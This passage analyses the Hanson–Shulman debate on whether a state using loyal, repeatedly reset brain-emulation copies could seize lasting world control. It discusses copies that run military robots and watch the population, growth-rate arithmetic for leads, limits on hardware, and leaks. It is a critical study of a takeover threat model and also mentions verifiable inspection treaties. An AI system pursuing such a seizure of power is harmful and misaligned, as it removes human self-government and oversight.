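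Hanson came closer to an explanation in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a later blog post about Shulman's paper. He suggested that an emulation could agree, before being copied, to the terms of the copy's life, including that it ends when the copy can no longer pay for its hardware. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't produce enough, yet they mostly respected their neighbours' property. Hanson thought that property, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains Shulman wanted, without shared values. Emulations would already need property rights to protect them from other people's copies, and applying the same rules within a family of copies would take little extra effort.

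He also argued that strong loyalty works best in small groups. Values are more unified within one brain than within a family, and more within a firm than within a nation. If loyal groups of copies were worthwhile, we should expect organisations somewhat larger than today's, but he saw no reason to expect one that covered the world. Evolution and culture have long shaped people to be good team members, so pushing further would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility.

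His most practical objection is that a project loses what its copies have learned if it keeps replacing them from one saved state. It could let the copies specialise instead, but it couldn't merge them afterwards, because nobody knows how to combine ten people's memories in one brain. A single version that does every job tolerably may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Shulman's paper allows for new saved states after a copy has learned something useful, so a project could keep separate versions for different jobs, such as a chemist and a programmer. It would then have to test the loyalty of each version, and the versions would diverge further the longer they worked.

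Hanson's argument about scale concedes much of the case that loyal copies could help a leader keep its lead. The leader needs only a staff that won't sell the design, not a civilisation of loyal copies, and Hanson accepts that the workers in one line of business may all be copies of the same highly trained emulation and would coordinate a bit better for that reason. His point about learning is a stronger objection, because a leader that resets its engineers often enough to be sure of their loyalty will improve its design more slowly.

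### Industrial Britain or lasting world control

Hanson thought that without a strong world government or a powerful cartel, no leader could get far enough ahead to take over the world. A leader might make many trillions of dollars more than anyone else, and its shareholders and neighbours would become far richer than Bill Gates. At most, a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. He thought self-interest would discourage the leader from wrecking things, as it usually discourages the rich and powerful.

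Britain's dominance was large but far from complete. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that in 1860 Britain, with about 2% of the world's people, made about a fifth of its manufactured goods. By 1900 the United States had overtaken it. Britain had also stopped trying to keep its methods at home. Parliament lifted the ban on skilled workers emigrating in 1824 and the remaining controls on exporting machinery in 1843, partly because manufacturers wanted the revenue from selling machines abroad.

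In Shulman's scenario, the leader is a state with a large share of the world's computers. It fills its server farms with copies of a few loyal experts. Some copies run military robots and vehicles and others watch the population, which makes the government safe from revolt. The rest do research at a thousand or a million times human speed, set up new industry within days, and extend the state's control to the rest of the planet. Shulman thought the result would be far more extreme than any historical empire. He also thought it would last, because the government's emulated staff would be repeatedly reset to saved versions of themselves, so their aims would never change.

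He wrote that this research would take billions of person-years. The two million emulated researchers in the earlier example would take 500 years to do the first billion. If they first cut the computing power each emulation needs by a factor of a thousand, the same hardware could do it in six months. The scenario therefore needs either a very large cut in computing requirements before the main effort begins or much more hardware.

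Nuclear weapons are another obstacle for the leader. Shulman noted that a foreign attack on the leader would mean nuclear war, as it would today, but other countries' weapons protect them from the leader in the same way. His 2010 paper offers a possible answer, in which he considers an attacker that can destroy its enemy completely but will lose 90% of its own inhabitants in return. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could treat it as routine deletion and replace the lost members as it built new hardware with the spoils of war.

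How quickly a country could recover from losing hardware depends on how fast its hardware grows. If hardware doubles every month, a country that has lost 90% of it recovers in a little over three months. If it doubles every 15 years, recovery takes about 50 years. A state run partly by emulations would probably also have human leaders and citizens, who couldn't be restored from backups.

The same loyal copies could help prevent such a war. Shulman suggests that rival states could form joint inspection teams with copies from each side, let them look anywhere, and regularly restore them from old saved states so that they couldn't carry secrets home. If that worked, a leader could give up its lead in return for a treaty it could verify.

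Hanson told Shulman that his comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and asked whether any social scientist found them plausible. Miller, an economist, said yes. Shulman replied that countries mostly refrain from plundering one another because they gain more by trading, and that this reason weakens if a human's labour is worth less than it costs to keep the human alive. But foreigners would still own land, mines, power stations and chip factories, and a leader in a hurry might find it quicker to buy from them than to fight them.

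A week after his first post, Hanson conceded that if a breakthrough in modelling came last, when computing was already cheap, one group could suddenly become enormously wealthy and might use that wealth to seek an overwhelming military advantage. On present evidence, modelling will probably come last, so the case he treated as an exception may be the more likely one.

### What a year's lead is worth

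Hanson's comparison with Britain also has to fit his own forecast of how fast an emulation economy would grow. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he predicted a change more dramatic than the agricultural or industrial revolutions. An economy that now doubles every 15 years or so would soon double every week to every month (quoted in Econlib, 2008). In Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), he again forecast a doubling every month or faster. He argues that growth would be this fast because copying workers is much quicker than raising them.

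The table shows how much larger the leader's output would be than that of a rival following the same path.

| Leader's head start | Output doubles every 15 years | Every month | Every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1.0003 times | 1.05 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 months | 1.008 times | 4 times | about 400 times |
| 1 year | 1.05 times | about 4,100 times | over 10¹⁵ times |

At today's growth rate, a year's lead is worth about 5% of output. If output doubled every month, a year's lead would be worth a factor of about 4,100, because output would double twelve times. A two-day lead would then matter as much as a year's lead does now.

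Angus Maddison, another economic historian, put Britain's output per person in 1870 at nearly four times the world average. If output doubled every month, a leader would have about the same advantage over a rival two months behind. With the one-year lead that Hanson expected, it would produce about 4,000 times as much as its rival, a ratio about a thousand times Britain's. His comparison with Britain still works if leads shrink to weeks, or if the leader can't start doubling monthly until its rivals do too.

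### Whether one project could grow that fast alone

The monthly figure applies to a world in which everyone uses emulations. To pull ahead, a leader must grow that fast while the economy around it still doubles every 15 years.

A leading project could keep adding emulated workers for a while without new machines by improving its software. Hanson expected that the computing each emulation needs could easily be cut by a factor of about a thousand. That would let the number of emulated workers double every month for ten months. The sanity tests in the earlier example allow that pace if the emulations run at a hundred times human speed, but not at ten times.

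Buying up existing hardware would add several more doublings. If the leader starts with 1% of the world's suitable computers and doubles its share every month, it has all of them in less than seven months. Further growth would require making new computers. A modern chip factory takes years to build, and a single wafer spends about three months going through it. Shulman pointed to the idle minerals and energy on Earth and elsewhere in the solar system, and suggested that fully automated nanotechnology might double its own capacity in less than a week. No such industry exists. Emulated engineers might develop it, but they would first have to build and test things at the speed of ordinary factories.

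Until then the leader depends on other people. In 1999 Hanson warned against "dreams of autarky", his term for imagining future groups as far more self-sufficient than real ones. Small isolated groups do become more capable over time, he wrote, but small groups that trade remain far ahead of them. In his 2008 list, he added that if a winner needs inputs from other firms, its suppliers share in its gains. A leader that needs every chip in the world will make chip manufacturers very rich, and they could use the money to back a rival.

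Yudkowsky answered that computing works somewhat differently. A typical computer does most of its work on its own general-purpose chips, although specialised machines elsewhere could do parts of it faster. Factories might similarly come to make most things on site. But he expected automation to spread gradually, with people running larger and larger systems before disappearing from them. Hanson added that an automated factory can still buy its parts elsewhere.

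Together, the software savings and the existing hardware would give the leader 16 or 17 doublings, or about 100,000 times as many emulated workers as it started with. Its physical output would grow much less, because 100,000 times as many engineers can't make 100,000 times as much steel in the same mills. So the leader could plausibly grow at Hanson's rate for a year or so in research, software and other work done on computers, before slowing to the rate at which factories can make more chips. A year at Hanson's rate is long enough to open the 4,100-fold gap in those fields, unless the leader's discoveries reach its rivals sooner.

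### Whether leaks would speed up too

Emulations would speed up thinking more than anything else. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon imagined a leader with a four-year lead, like the one the United States had with the atomic bomb. If its emulations ran at a thousand times human speed, they would have 4,000 years to think. Salamon wanted them to use the time to develop safety measures, but they could equally well use it to extend the lead. They would still receive only four years' worth of chips and outside news.

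Yudkowsky described a much shorter lead. Suppose emulations already run at ten thousand times human speed, and one state finds a way to make them 50% faster, fifty minutes before anyone else. Those fifty minutes are nearly a year for its emulations, which find a couple more improvements of the same size in that time. They then run more than three times as fast as its rivals' emulations, and Yudkowsky thought the first discovery could lead to world domination. He said this would not happen if the competitors traded all their improvements, or if most of the research each one used came from outside.

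Leaks could have the same effect if they sped up as much as research does, but someone first has to get hold of the knowledge, and then the rival's engineers have to understand it and adapt it to their own design. Suppose the first step takes a month and the second takes eleven months of human work, which together roughly match the one-year delay that Mansfield found in ordinary industries. If the rival has emulated engineers running at a hundred times human speed, the second step takes a little over three days. The total delay is then about 34 days, and a leader that doubles every month stays just over twice as far along as the rival. If the rival has only human engineers, the delay remains a year and the leader remains 4,100 times as far along.

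Leaks may well keep rivals close once several projects have fast emulations, as Hanson expected. They help a rival much less if it is still trying to build its first one. A leader can also make rivals take longer than a month to get its knowledge by leaving the research to emulations, which no competitor can hire. But renting hardware all over the world would make theft easier again.
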